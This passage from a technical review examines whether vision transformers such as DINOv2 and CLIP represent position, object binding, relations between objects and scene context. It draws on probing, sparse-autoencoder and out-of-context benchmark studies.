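Turning the pictures upside down reduced DINOv2's score to 0.476, but most of that loss probably comes from the upside-down pixels within each patch, not from sky no longer being at the top. The version with no position information can't distinguish the top of a picture from the bottom, yet its score fell almost as far, from 0.757 to 0.482, so its loss must come from the patches themselves.

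Position bias does more harm when there are few labels and the images are unlike photographs. A classifier with few examples can confuse a region's location with its material, and more examples help correct the error. In one test, the researchers labeled a few regions in micrographs of a nickel alloy and trained a classifier to segment the rest, using the models' tokens and simple image filters. After the first labels, the classifier scored 0.57 with tokens from the ALiBi version and 0.29 with tokens from DINOv2. With more labels, the best scores were 0.75 with the ALiBi version and 0.69 with DINOv2.

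The altered models also have weaknesses that the benchmarks don't show. When the researchers enlarged a picture to about two and a half times the largest training size, the ALiBi version's tokens represented local colour and texture more and whole objects less. The version with no position information was worse. It also gives identical patches identical tokens, so it can't distinguish a cat's pure white shoulder from a pure white background. Some information about arrangement therefore helps a model recognise objects, even if knowing where they sit in the frame doesn't help.

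### Could position explain CLIP's context-dependent features?

Position alone probably doesn't explain the context-dependent features in CLIP. Ro and colleagues trained their dictionaries on tokens from CLIP's final layer, and Pawlowsky and colleagues found little position bias in CLIP's output. A purely positional feature would also have a low CDS.

Position could still play some role even if position bias is low. The probes were trained on only a few dozen patches per image, so they would detect position only where it stands out. They could easily miss a few positional features among the tens of thousands in CLIP's dictionaries.

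Features that combine position with content are harder to rule out. A sky feature might fire on plain blue patches, but only near the top of the frame. The probes would miss it because it would not fire on a micrograph, yet it would be a clear case of position statistics. A better test would be to shift whole photographs so that whatever leaves one edge reappears at the opposite edge, which changes each patch's place in the frame but keeps most of its neighbours the same. Pawlowsky and colleagues ran this test on DINOv2 but measured only segmentation, so how individual CLIP features would respond remains an open question.

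None of this evidence rules out co-occurrence statistics as an explanation. A network can learn that sinks and stoves appear together without any information about where either one is. The version of DINOv2 with no position information can use only what the patches contain and which patches appear together, yet its segmentation scores were within 0.01 of the original's on all three benchmarks.

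## Do any features track relations between objects?

A feature that tracks a relation should respond differently to a hydrant on top of a mailbox and a hydrant beside one, wherever the pair appears in the image. No published feature has passed exactly this test. The best evidence for relational information comes from a few unusual features and from experiments that compare patches or objects in pairs.

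### What do "Elsewhere" features compute?

Fel and colleagues found "Elsewhere" features in DINOv2, which fire around an object but not on it, and stop firing when the object is removed. For several ImageNet classes, such as rabbit, fox and cat, these were among the model's three most important features. To test what such a feature depends on, they masked random parts of a picture 8,000 times and, for each patch, averaged the feature's activation over the runs in which that patch stayed visible. The feature depended most on the patches showing the animal itself.

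Fel and colleagues interpret this as a conditional negation, "not the object, but the object exists", and as a sign that the model has learned a fuzzy spatial logic. A simpler explanation is that attention may copy a "rabbit" signal to every patch, and something may then suppress it on the rabbit.

The features' importance for classification is evidence only that the model copies information between patches. The classifier uses the average of the patch tokens together with the class token, so it receives a feature's total activation over the patches but no information about where the feature was active. Suppose an ear feature has a strength of 6 on 10 patches, and an "Elsewhere" feature has a strength of 1 on 200. If both are equally aligned with the class "rabbit", the ear feature contributes 60 units and the "Elsewhere" feature contributes 200 because it is active on many more patches.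 If the "Elsewhere" feature were also active on the rabbit, its contribution would be even larger.

The gap might come from the dictionary rather than from DINOv2. The dictionary uses only about eight features per token, and a rabbit patch needs several of them for fur, ears and outline. A signal that a rabbit is present adds little there, so training may push the autoencoder to leave it out. Researchers could test this by training a dictionary that allows, say, 32 features per token. If the "Elsewhere" features then appeared on the animal too, the dictionary would be the cause of the gap.

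If the gap remained, pasting a ball into the picture would help explain it. A conditional negation should be active on the ball, because a ball is not a rabbit. If the signal is instead weak on any patch with a lot of detail of its own, it should also drop on the ball.

Suppose the feature passes both tests. It could still be the result of one subtraction. Let $g$ be the rabbit signal that attention has copied to every patch, and $\ell_i$ the evidence that patch $i$ itself shows a rabbit. Then

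$$f_i = \text{ReLU}(g - \ell_i)$$

gives 2 on the grass (if $g = 2$ and $\ell_i = 0$), 0 on the rabbit (if $\ell_i = 5$) and 0 everywhere in a picture with no rabbit. This is exactly the pattern that Fel and colleagues describe, so at this point "conditional negation" and "copy and suppress" are two names for the same computation. It relates a patch to an object, which is more than a list of objects does, but it carries no information about how two objects stand to each other.

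### Features that need a combination

The features that Han and colleagues found in CLIP seem closer to a relation, because they depend on more than one thing. Besides "Despair", with its pills and frowning face, they describe a "roaring face" feature that needs eyes and a nose, not just an open mouth.

A feature can need two things at once without multiplying its evidence, because the encoder of a sparse autoencoder has a threshold. If the pills and the face each supply 12 units and the threshold is 15, the feature's activation is

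$$\text{ReLU}(12 + 12 - 15) = 9$$

with both present, and $\text{ReLU}(12 - 15) = 0$ with only one. A feature can therefore require a combination although it does nothing more than add up evidence from things that often appear together.

Unlike a relation, a conjunction of this kind ignores arrangement. The "despair" feature would be a plain conjunction if it were just as active when the pills appeared in an advertisement on the wall behind the frowning person. The "roaring face" feature is harder to judge from ordinary photographs because nearly every face has the eyes at the top, the nose below them and the mouth below that. A face with the same parts in the wrong order would show whether the feature depends on the arrangement or only on the parts.

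Han and colleagues chose these examples by hand. They describe the non-local features in late layers as "often compositional", but they don't count how many need a combination, and their evidence for these two features is example pictures and attribution maps. The examples show that such features probably exist, but not how common they are.

Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested more systematically whether frequent pairing explains this kind of feature in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*. They studied how an OpenCLIP model recognises abstract ideas in icons, such as "angry" in a picture of a face and flames. They split the model's computations into features, labelled these with concrete words such as "fire", and estimated how much each word's features contributed to the abstract answer. They then added noise to the features that accounted for half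 of the traced contribution. At one noise level, this cut the probability of the right answer to roughly a seventh, while the same noise on random features had almost no effect.

They then checked whether the concrete words that contributed most were also the ones that appear most often with the abstract word in the training captions. The average rank correlation was only about 0.07. After correction for the number of tests, between 0% and 5.2% of the individual correlations remained significant, depending on how the researchers grouped the images.

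This is good evidence that the model does not simply reproduce word pairings from captions. It is weaker evidence against an explanation based on visual co-occurrence. A picture of an angry face in flames may have a caption that never mentions fire, so the network could learn the pairing from the pixels and the caption count would not include it. Errors in the feature labels, which depend on a language model's annotations, would also push the correlation towards zero.

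### Which patches belong to one object?

To represent a hydrant on a mailbox, a network needs some way to track which patches belong to which object. Psychologists call this grouping object binding. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) used labelled scenes from the ADE20K dataset to train probes that decide from two patch tokens whether the patches belong to the same object.

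An ordinary linear probe is unsuitable for this. If it scores a pair as $s(x, y) = w \cdot x + w \cdot y + b$, then

$$s(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(s(x, x) + s(y, y)\big)$$

Any patch belongs to the same object as itself, so $s(x, x)$ and $s(y, y)$ should both be positive. But then $s(x, y)$ is positive too, and the probe calls every pair "same". Li and colleagues therefore used a quadratic probe, which compares the two tokens directly:

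$$p(\text{same object}) = \sigma(x^\top W y + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability, and $W$ is a learned symmetric matrix. Attention also compares tokens through products of this kind, so in principle the network could use the same information to set its attention weights.

Always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time, and a simple threshold on the distance between the two tokens reached 77.2%. The quadratic probe reached 90.2% on DINOv2-Large and 86.7% to 88.8% on the other three DINOv2 sizes. It reached 84.2% on a supervised model, 82.9% on CLIP and only 76.3% on a masked autoencoder. Training a network to predict hidden pixels evidently does not guarantee that object membership will be easy to read from its patch tokens, even though the task rewards using context.

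The probe also outperformed probes that first assigned each patch to a class, which suggests that it detects more than whether two patches belong to the same class. In a test picture with two identical red cars, the middle layers of DINOv2 distinguished the cars, but later layers increasingly grouped them together. The model must rely partly on position to distinguish the cars, because without position information identical patches get identical tokens.

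Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, examined what such a probe detects and found a strong dependence on distance. On large objects in DINOv3, the average probability that the probe assigned to "same object" fell from 0.74 for patches less than three patches apart to 0.50 for those 22 to 32 apart. Objects of other sizes followed nearly the same curve. On a second dataset, COCO, the probability fitted

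$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

with $\lambda \approx 5.5$ patches and $c \approx 0.43$. The local part of the signal thus shrinks to about 37% of its strength every five or six patches, while a constant part remains at any distance. CLIP showed a similar decline, and the masked autoencoder had almost no signal to measure.

The constant part seems to reflect object class. The probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes. The gap was still 12.6 points after matching pairs by distance, and 13.1 after matching by object size. A simple measure of token similarity had a gap of only 4.8 to 6.0 points, so similar-looking patches do not fully explain the effect.

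Proximity and shared category could therefore explain much of what looks like object binding. Together they would even separate the identical cars, which are in different places. One picture from Li and colleagues is harder to explain this way, because their probe separates overlapping deer and links disconnected parts of a single deer. But it is only one picture, and Singal found that the signal is often weakest in such cases, where parts of an object lie far apart or its neighbours belong to the same class.

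Li and colleagues also tested whether the information matters. In layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, they took the component of each token that the probe uses, shuffled it among the patches, and retrained the segmentation probes. The score for outlining individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, and the loss on one of DINOv2's training objectives rose from 0.618 to 0.675. When they instead gave every patch the average component of its true object, that score rose from 35.1% to 37.0%.

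The shuffled component clearly contains useful information, but some of that information is probably about class. Shuffling it also lowered the score for segmentation by class, from 44.1% to 39.2%, and that task does not require telling one car from another. Attention weights in the middle layers correlated only modestly with the probe's scores, at 0.16 and 0.20 in two examples. The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown that object binding itself improves performance.

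### Same or different?

Judging whether two objects are the same is a useful test because the answer does not depend on what the objects are. Knowing which things usually appear together does not help a network compare two shapes it has never seen. For a long time, convolutional networks did poorly on such tests. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) describes earlier work in which these networks succeeded on pictures like those in their training data but did much worse when the same relation appeared in other kinds of pictures.

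Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, studied how vision transformers process same-different relations between objects. They fine-tuned each model on 6,400 pictures of objects in 16 shapes and 16 colours. In one task, the model had to determine whether two objects matched in both shape and colour. In a harder task, it was given two pairs and had to determine whether both showed the same relation, so two mismatched pairs also counted as "same". They also tested the models from the first task on photorealistic pictures of 3D objects, without further training. Chance accuracy was 50% on each test.

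| Pretraining | Two objects | Two objects, photorealistic | Two pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 99.3% | 93.9% | 98.3% |
| DINOv2 | 99.5% | 48.0% | 98.2% |
| ImageNet labels | 97.5% | 53.0% | 89.3% |
| DINO | 95.6% | 50.9% | 87.7% |
| Masked autoencoder | 98.0% | 52.4% | 93.4% |
| None | 80.5% | 49.9% | 50.1% |

In CLIP's early layers, attention stayed mostly within each object. In later layers, it moved between the two objects in a pair and, in the harder task, between the two pairs. A person might solve the problem in the same order. The early layers also stored shape and colour separately. When the researchers replaced one object's colour information with another's, the model changed its answer as if the colour in the picture had changed.

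They then looked for the relation itself by training a linear probe on the tokens of a pair, which gave one direction for "same" and another for "different". Adding the "different" direction to a matching pair in layer 5 made CLIP treat the pair as mismatched, whatever the objects were. As a control, they added the direction that a pair already expressed, which did not reliably change the answer. The intervention also worked in DINOv2 but not in the other models.

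This is the clearest case of a direction that represents a relation, and the intervention shows that the model uses it. But it is only abstract up to a point. When Lepori and colleagues inserted artificial shapes and colours directly into the model's tokens, the comparison worked well for sums of familiar representations, less well for blends between them, and not at all for random vectors. The model therefore isn't relying on a memorised list of objects, but the comparison still depends on inputs that resemble familiar ones.

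DINOv2 had the same kind of internal "same" and "different" directions as CLIP and scored nearly perfectly on coloured shapes, yet it did no better than guessing on the photorealistic pictures. It may have failed at recognising rotated 3D objects rather than at comparing them. Either way, finding a relational direction on one set of pictures does not show that the model can apply the relation elsewhere.

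These models were fine-tuned on the task for 200 passes through the data, so the experiments show what a pretrained network can learn but don't show which features it had beforehand. Pretraining helped, since the network without it scored only 50.1% on pairs. But two extra training objectives, one to separate shape from colour and one to encourage attention in the right order, raised that network's score to 94.1%. It scored 77.4% on unfamiliar combinations of shape and colour.

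*Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning* (Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky, 2025) compared four architectures on simplified versions of a visual reasoning test. A network built to handle relations by combining simple operations generalised better than the vision transformer and matched human behaviour more closely.

### Relations without fine-tuning

In *Intuition Vectors from Pretrained Representations Steer Diffusion-Based Reasoning*, Haim and McNamee (2026) avoided the fine-tuning problem by leaving the vision models unchanged. They used puzzles from ARC, in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another. For each example, they subtracted the class token of the input grid from that of the output grid. They then checked whether this difference was closer to the average difference for its own rule than to the average for any of the other 793 rules.

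This held for 87.2% of the examples with DINOv3 and 86.9% with a masked autoencoder, compared with 38.3% for an untrained vision transformer, 43.9% for raw pixels and about 0.1% for guessing. When the researchers recoloured every example at random, so that colour no longer identified a rule, the trained models still reached 75.5% to 77.5%. Shuffling the cells of a correct answer rotated its difference vector by 15 to 19 degrees in the trained models and by at most about 7 degrees in the controls, so the vectors depend on how the cells are arranged as well as on how many there are of each colour.

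The masked autoencoder did almost as well as DINOv3, although a model of the same type and size scored near chance on object binding. The binding probe used pairs of patch tokens, whereas this test used the class token, so a low score on one does not mean a network lacks relational information. But the relations in this test hold between two grids, not between objects in one scene. A rule may also have a typical visual effect, such as filling in empty areas, that identifies it without any understanding of the rule.

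In a different test, the same models sorted pictures by an abstract concept after seeing six examples with it and six without. DINOv3 was right 64.2% of the time for line drawings and 58.2% for natural photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. Unchanged vision models therefore contain relational information, but it is harder to use when the pictures are photographs.

*Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) tested complete vision-language models, which can also draw on a language model. The models saw two pictures with the same pattern, such as small–large–small, and a made-up name for them. They then had to apply the name to either a picture with the same pattern but new objects or one with the old objects but a different pattern. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini chose the picture with the same pattern in 32% of trials and Claude Haiku 4.5 in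 43%, while three stronger commercial models always chose it. In the Gemma 4 family, the rate rose from 26% for the smallest model to 100% for the largest.

In the open models, early layers grouped the pictures by their objects and later layers by their pattern. When a model answered directly, its choice reflected which grouping was stronger at the end. This shows that relational information can override a match between familiar objects. However, the analysis covered layers that lead to a written answer, so the relational stage may be in the language model rather than in the vision transformer that supplies it with image tokens.

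## What happens when an object appears in the wrong scene, or in no scene at all?

Moving an object to a scene where it rarely appears breaks co-occurrence statistics but leaves the object unchanged. A network that relies on those statistics should recognise the object less often, especially when the pairing is more unusual. This decline would not rule out contextual reasoning, since people also miss a hydrant more often in a kitchen. Researchers can also examine the errors to see whether the network still contained evidence of the object when it gave the wrong answer.

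Some of the main experiments of this kind test image classifiers, whose patch tokens can be inspected. Others test whole vision-language models, in which a language model writes the answer and its priors may affect the result. These experiments don't measure individual sparse-autoencoder features.

### A scale from matching to mismatched

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) built a benchmark, ImageNet-OOC1k, to measure degrees of mismatch between an object and its scene. They cut 12,321 objects from 918 classes out of ImageNet photographs. They also removed the main object from 1,137 photographs, filled the hole with an inpainting program, and checked every result by eye. Of these backgrounds, 558 show nature, 533 show human surroundings such as roads, tables and rooms, and 46 fit neither group.

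They then pasted the objects onto 260 of the backgrounds, which gave almost 954,000 pictures. They chose each object's position and size at random, so a dog may float halfway up the picture even if the background originally contained another dog. Random placement breaks the relation between objects and surfaces equally often at every degree of mismatch, so if accuracy changes with mismatch, the cause is more likely to be which things go together than where the object is placed.

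To order the pairings, the researchers used the last layer of ordinary ImageNet classifiers. This layer has one weight vector for each class, and classes that call for similar visual evidence tend to have similar vectors. For classes $i$ and $j$ in model $m$, with weight vectors $u_i$ and $u_j$, the distance is

$$D_{ij}^{(m)} = 1 - \frac{u_i^{(m)} \cdot u_j^{(m)}}{\lVert u_i^{(m)} \rVert\,\lVert u_j^{(m)} \rVert}$$

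They standardised these distances and averaged them over ten classifiers, five vision transformers and five convolutional networks. For each background, they ranked the classes by their distance from the class of the missing object. If the photograph originally showed a jacamar, a tropical bird, other birds get low ranks and household objects get high ones. The scale therefore compares the inserted object with the missing one, and only indirectly with the scene.

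### How accuracy falls

All 35 models that Bersch and colleagues tested, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and a version of CLIP, became less accurate as the distance grew. Accuracy was 9 to 19 percentage points lower at the 25 most distant ranks than at the 25 closest, with an average drop of 14.5 points. The decline was gradual, with each additional 100 ranks lowering the odds of a correct answer by about 4%. A system that weighs local evidence against a prior, as in Torralba and Sinha's formula, would behave similarly.

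The researchers also tested objects and backgrounds separately. Replacing an object's natural background with plain black, plain white or random noise lowered the models' accuracy by 12 to 16 points. When only the background was left, six representative models still named the missing object in 13.3% of pictures on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes closest to the missing object's class, roughly nine times the chance rate. A background evidently narrows down what kind of object to expect, even when it doesn't identify the object.

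Pasted objects can look odd for reasons unrelated to mismatch, so Bersch and colleagues looked for artifacts that might explain the decline. They measured 18 properties of the composites, such as the object's size, position and outline, and none correlated with distance above 0.027. They then fitted a regression that gave every background and every cutout its own baseline. All 35 models still declined, but the average decline shrank from 14.5 points to 9.9. Roughly a third of the original decline therefore arose because cutouts that are hard to recognise on any background appeared more often at large distances.

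Accounting for visible edges around the cutouts barely changed the typical slope, from −0.585 to −0.583 points per 100 ranks in a separate sample of 30,000 composites. The controls can't rule out mismatches between a particular object and scene, such as an object lit from the left in a scene lit from the right. If such mismatches are more common between unrelated classes, they could explain some of the remaining decline.

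### What the distance measures

The steady decline appears only with some definitions of distance. Bersch and colleagues kept the pictures and the models' answers fixed and reordered the pairings in several other ways.

| Distance between classes | Accuracy from the closest pairings to the most distant |
|---|---|
| Weights of ten ImageNet classifiers | Falls by 14.5 points |
| Weights of linear probes on DINO, DINOv2 and a masked autoencoder | Falls by 12.0 points |
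| Similarity of example photographs in DINOv2 | Falls, then rises to about 2 points above its start |
| Similarity of class names in CLIP's text encoder | Falls, then rises above its start |
| Number of steps in WordNet, a hierarchy of English words | Falls, then rises |

The second row is good evidence that the result is not circular, because its probes used models that had no part in building the original scale. Recognition also fell, by 13.3 points on average, in whole families of models that had contributed nothing to the scale. But both scales that give a steady decline came from training a classifier to tell ImageNet's classes apart. Although the paper's title uses the term "semantic distance", recognition would not fall steadily if the pairings were ordered by meaning, as they are in WordNet.

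Simple addition may explain why classifier weights work so well. Suppose that a background adds 4 units of evidence in the direction of the weights for "jacamar", and that all classes have weight vectors of the same length. A class whose weights have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with those of "jacamar" then gains 2 units from the background, while a class with a similarity of 0 gains none. The gain falls linearly as the distance $D$ grows, and the network can produce it without understanding the scene. The background helps "jacamar" most, which makes "jacamar" a stronger competitor to similar birds, but on average their own gain from the background seems to outweigh the added competition.

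On 76 of the 260 backgrounds, accuracy tended to rise with distance. This happened more often in human surroundings, whereas the backgrounds with the steepest declines mostly showed nature. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes may create stronger expectations, while a room or a street can contain many kinds of object. Weak expectations could explain accuracy staying flat, but they alone would not make it rise. Competition between similar classes might. If a desk suggests a laptop, a pasted notebook computer has to compete with a very similar class, but a pasted dog does not. The researchers did not test this explanation, and they describe the cause as unclear.

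### Errors in which patches still name the object

A wrong answer could mean that the network never detected the object, or that it detected the object but the background then determined the final class. To distinguish these cases, Bersch and colleagues examined 75,000 composites in ViT-B/16, a base-sized vision transformer. They used a technique called the logit lens, which applies the model's final classifier to each patch token at each layer, and recorded the highest-scoring class. This produces a 14 by 14 map of class names for each layer.

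The model classified 57.2% of the composites correctly. The researchers called an error "found-but-lost" if at least 20 of the 196 output patch tokens predicted the right class, and "no detection" otherwise. Found-but-lost errors occurred on 14.1% of composites and made up about a third of the errors. No-detection errors were more common and accounted for most of the decline in accuracy with distance. When the model misclassifies an object in an unlikely place, it is therefore usually because few patches predict the right class.

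The correct class was among the model's top five predictions in 98.7% of found-but-lost errors, typically in second place, compared with only 37% of no-detection errors. In the found-but-lost cases, the patch tokens and the class token both moved towards the correct class until the next-to-last block. In the last step, the patch tokens kept moving towards it, but the class token moved away. Bersch and colleagues interpret this as a failure of aggregation, meaning that the patch tokens contain evidence of the object but the model does not combine it into the right answer.

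If that evidence is still available, a simple rule should be able to recover some of the lost answers. The researchers' rule compares how widely the patches that name each of the top two classes are scattered. If $\mathcal{P}_c$ is the set of patches naming class $c$ in the next-to-last block, $\mathbf{x}_p$ is the grid position of patch $p$ and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_c$ is the average position, then

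$$\text{spread}(c) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}_c|} \sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}_c} \lVert \mathbf{x}_p - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_c \rVert$$

Four patches in a tight square have a spread of 0.71, and four in the corners of the grid have a spread of 9.19. The rule swaps the first and second choices if the second choice's spread is more than one patch smaller, their scores differ by less than 1, and their classes are more than 0.5 apart on a distance scale from 0 to 1. The last condition prevents swaps between classes that are close together, such as two breeds of dog.

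In ViT-B/16, the rule recovered 4,277 found-but-lost errors and happened to correct 428 others, but it broke 456 answers that had been right. The net gain was

$$\frac{4277 + 428 - 456}{75000} \approx 5.7\%$$

The researchers chose the thresholds on these same pictures, so the figure probably overstates how well the rule works. They then applied the rule unchanged to four other vision transformers.

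| Model | Found-but-lost errors, share of all composites | Found-but-lost errors recovered per correct answer broken | Net gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 14.1% | 9.4 | 5.7 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 8.3% | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| ViT-RelPos-B/16 | 14.9% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | 8.2% | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| ViT-S/16 | 5.7% | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The rule helped every model, but it helped the one the researchers had tuned it on much more than the others. ViT-RelPos-B/16 made the largest share of found-but-lost errors even though it has no class token and averages its patch tokens instead, so the class token can't be the whole cause.

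The rule relies on an object occupying one part of a picture, while evidence from a scene tends to be spread out. This is true wherever the object appears, so the rule remains useful when the object is not in its usual scene. ViT-B/16's patch tokens contain enough information to apply the rule, but the model's own answers evidently don't make full use of that information.

However, an object's label can sometimes be read from a patch that contains none of the object. The cutouts cover about 10% of the picture on average, or some 20 patches, but the label could be read from an average of 142 patches in the clearest correct cases and about 54 in found-but-lost errors. Even in the errors, most of these patches must have been background patches that received the information through attention.

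This fits the finding by Shi and colleagues that the patch most similar to the class token usually lies outside the main object. In a supervised vision transformer, this was true from early in training and barely changed even as classification steadily improved. Object information seems to reach background tokens from the start of training.

How far an object's influence on background features reaches depends on the model. *Object Context Leaves a Halo* (2026) reports an experiment on DINOv2 that kept a background patch identical and changed its surroundings. In models with registers, the features of patches within about 16 pixels of an object changed 8–20% more than those of distant patches at the same place in the frame. The difference was largest in the middle layers and shrank towards the output. In models without registers, distance from the object made almost no difference.

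The number of patches classified as an object therefore reflects both local evidence and how far the network has already spread a tentative answer. A found-but-lost error may simply occur when two answers have each spread to many patches and are nearly tied. If so, it is unsurprising that the correct class usually comes second. Bersch and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established what causes these errors.

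### Naming the scene from one object

The reverse experiment removes the scene and keeps the object. Vilas and colleagues tested two vision-language models this way. When shown one object on a grey background, LLaVA named the right scene 58.6% of the time and InternVL 53.4%. With the full picture, they scored 96.2% and 97.0%.

To find out which objects give a scene away, the researchers fitted a regression to the answers:

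$$\ln \frac{p}{1 - p} = b_0 + b_F F + b_S S + b_A A + b_T T$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a correct answer. Frequency ($F$) is the share of pictures of a scene that contain the object. Specificity ($S$) is, of all the pictures that contain the object, the share that show that scene. Walls are frequent in bedrooms but not specific to them. Size ($A$) is the share of the picture that the object covers, and type ($T$) separates large fixed objects such as stoves from the smaller things found near them. The researchers put frequency, specificity and size on a common scale so that their coefficients are comparable.

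Specificity had the largest coefficient, at 0.78 for LLaVA and 0.70 for InternVL, so an increase of one standard deviation in specificity multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about $e^{0.78} \approx 2.2$ and $e^{0.70} \approx 2.0$, respectively. Frequency and size had smaller coefficients, between 0.45 and 0.57, and type made no significant difference after controlling for the other properties.

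People show a similar pattern. Wiesmann and Võ (2023), in *Disentangling diagnostic object properties for human scene categorization*, showed 64 people single objects cut from black-and-white photographs. The participants chose the right scene out of 16 in 73.3% of trials and told indoor from outdoor scenes in 96.6%. Across four experiments, the objects' frequency and specificity mattered most. People's own ratings of these properties predicted their answers better than counts from labelled photographs, the only measure Vilas and colleagues used for the models.

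The people's higher score doesn't show they are better at the task. Wiesmann and Võ chose typical objects that were easy to recognise, and no study has tested people and these two models on the same pictures.

### Why the resemblance to people settles little

Specificity would predict accuracy for almost any system that had learned which objects appear where. With one object and no surroundings, the best strategy is to choose the scene in which that object is most often found. Suppose that 90% of pictures with a toilet show bathrooms, while 35% of pictures with a chair show living rooms and the rest are spread over other scenes. This strategy would be right 90% of the time for toilets and 35% for chairs. More elaborate reasoning wouldn't help, because the picture contains nothing else to reason about. The shared pattern suggests that people and models have learned similar regularities, but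 it can't show what either would do with a whole scene.

A second experiment shows that the task requires little vision. Vilas and colleagues gave the language models inside or underlying the two systems only the object's name, and accepted any scene in which the object occurs. LLaVA's language model was right 79% of the time, compared with 85.5% for LLaVA when shown the object. InternVL's language model reached 94%, compared with 84.7% for the full system. Much of the apparent scene knowledge could therefore be in the language model, and the vision encoder could be doing little more than identifying the object.

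The vision encoder may still contribute information about the scene beyond the object's name. In a separate question, the models had to identify the object from a list in which each wrong option was typical of another scene. When LLaVA chose the wrong object, it still named the right scene 41.8% of the time, and InternVL did so 31.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The models must sometimes receive information about the scene even when they can't pick the right name, perhaps because a texture or shape is typical of kitchens or forests. However, the experiment measured only the combined system, so we can't tell which features of the vision encoder, if any, carry that information.

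### Unexpected objects in vision-language models

Two other benchmarks test whole vision-language models on objects that don't fit their surroundings. The first, *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025), asked models whether a picture contained a particular object. It began with 50 questions about objects that suited the scene, then changed the object in each question but kept the picture and the correct answer. For example, a question about a bat on a baseball field became one about a vehicle parked nearby. Four models scored between 96 and 100 on the original questions and between 58 and 61 on the new ones. The score combines missed objects and false alarms, and guessing gives about 50.

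Fifty questions is a small sample, and the new objects may also have been smaller or harder to see. The full benchmark has 2,000 questions about 1,000 pictures. For objects that were present, GPT-5 was given a list of the larger objects in the picture and selected smaller ones that it judged unlikely to appear with them. For objects that were absent, CLIP selected those that best matched a similar picture. Qwen3-VL-8B scored highest, at 79.55, followed by GPT-5 at 78.61. Both models date from 2025, so the scores don't show how well the best current systems would do.

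Object size explains only some of the difficulty. GPT-5 found 84% of the large unexpected objects, compared with 94% of the large objects in an older benchmark whose objects usually fit the scene. The choice of questions may also have lowered GPT-5's score in particular, because its own wrong guesses determined which objects it then had to find.

Most of the models overlooked objects that did not belong in the scene and reported expected objects that were missing, both errors that a strong prior would produce. In a picture of an office, GPT-5 saw the computer mouse but missed a train, and it reported a ball on a baseball field that had none. Further training on 600 similar questions raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score to 82.79, but it mainly helped the model reject expected objects that were missing and hardly helped it find objects that did not belong. The share of absent objects it correctly rejected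 rose from 84.7% to 89.8%, while the share of present objects it found rose only from 74.6% to 75.9%.

The second benchmark shows more directly that the surroundings interfere with recognizing an object. In *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to replace one object in each photograph with another that was closely, moderately or barely related to the scene. Six models then had to name the object in a marked region. They were right about 80% of the time for original objects, 50% for closely related replacements, and 40% for moderately or barely related ones.

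Most of that fall has little to do with mismatch. Accuracy stayed near 80% when the generator replaced an object with another of the same kind, so image generation itself did no harm. Closely related replacements lowered accuracy by 30 points even though they also suit their scenes, perhaps because they have less common names or are harder to draw. The effect of mismatch itself is closer to the 10-point difference between closely related and barely related objects.

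Adding noise to the pictures gives clearer evidence because the object stays the same. When Merlo and colleagues covered everything except the object with moderate noise, the models did better in every condition, probably in part because the noise marked the object's location. Heavy noise then made performance slightly worse for objects that suited the scene but improved it further for the least related objects, which suggests that the scene had been biasing the models towards wrong answers.

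Noise on the object had the opposite effect. At the highest noise level, models were better at naming the original objects if the surrounding scene was intact, and their correct answers were closer in meaning to the name of the scene. They were relying on what usually appears in such a scene, which works only when the object is one that usually appears there. In one of the models, the language model also directed more attention to objects that fitted the scene poorly, even when it named them incorrectly. The same happened with real photographs that contained no generated objects, so generation artifacts can't fully explain it. The language model evidently receives some information about the mismatch, but not enough to produce the right name.

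### When a fitting scene helps

If misplaced objects are harder to recognise because a model has learned what belongs where, objects in suitable scenes should be easier to recognise. Rajaei, Cichy and Soltanian-Zadeh (2025) tested this in *Does Human-Like Contextual Object Recognition Emerge from Language Supervision and Language-Guided Inference?* They placed simulated 3D objects in indoor scenes and on phase-scrambled versions of those scenes, which keep the general mixture of coarse and fine patterns but contain no recognisable things. People recognised objects better in the intact scenes, especially when the objects were partly hidden, crowded or seen from an unusual angle. In an abstract for the Vision Sciences Society's *Object Recognition* session (2025), Rajaei and Soltanian-Zadeh reported that, under hard conditions, people recognised 70% of objects in intact scenes and 54% in scrambled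 ones.

Convolutional networks and vision transformers trained only on images did not show the human advantage. Models trained on image–text pairs, such as CLIP, came much closer, particularly when they named objects by comparing the image with written labels. This result is evidence about the vision encoder itself, unlike the results for LLaVA or GPT-5, because CLIP has no language model that could work out an answer from the name of the scene.

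The result for image-only models seems to conflict with Bersch and colleagues, whose classifiers lost 12 to 16 points when objects lacked their natural backgrounds. An ImageNet classifier has learned which backgrounds go with its classes in photographs, and a simulated living room may look too different from those photographs to trigger the same associations, which could explain the difference. People's knowledge of living rooms does carry over to the simulation. If this explanation is right, the classifiers had learned regularities closely tied to how their training images looked, which supports the spatial-statistics reading.

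A natural scene does not always help a model recognise an object. Vilas and colleagues found that InternVL identified objects better in their original scenes than on grey (91% compared with 76%), while LLaVA did worse in the scenes (62% compared with 71%). *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* reports that people and image models both recognised objects less accurately in full pictures than in close crops, and that the models' accuracy dropped more. A full picture contains useful context, but it also contains other objects, so the viewer has to find the right one first.

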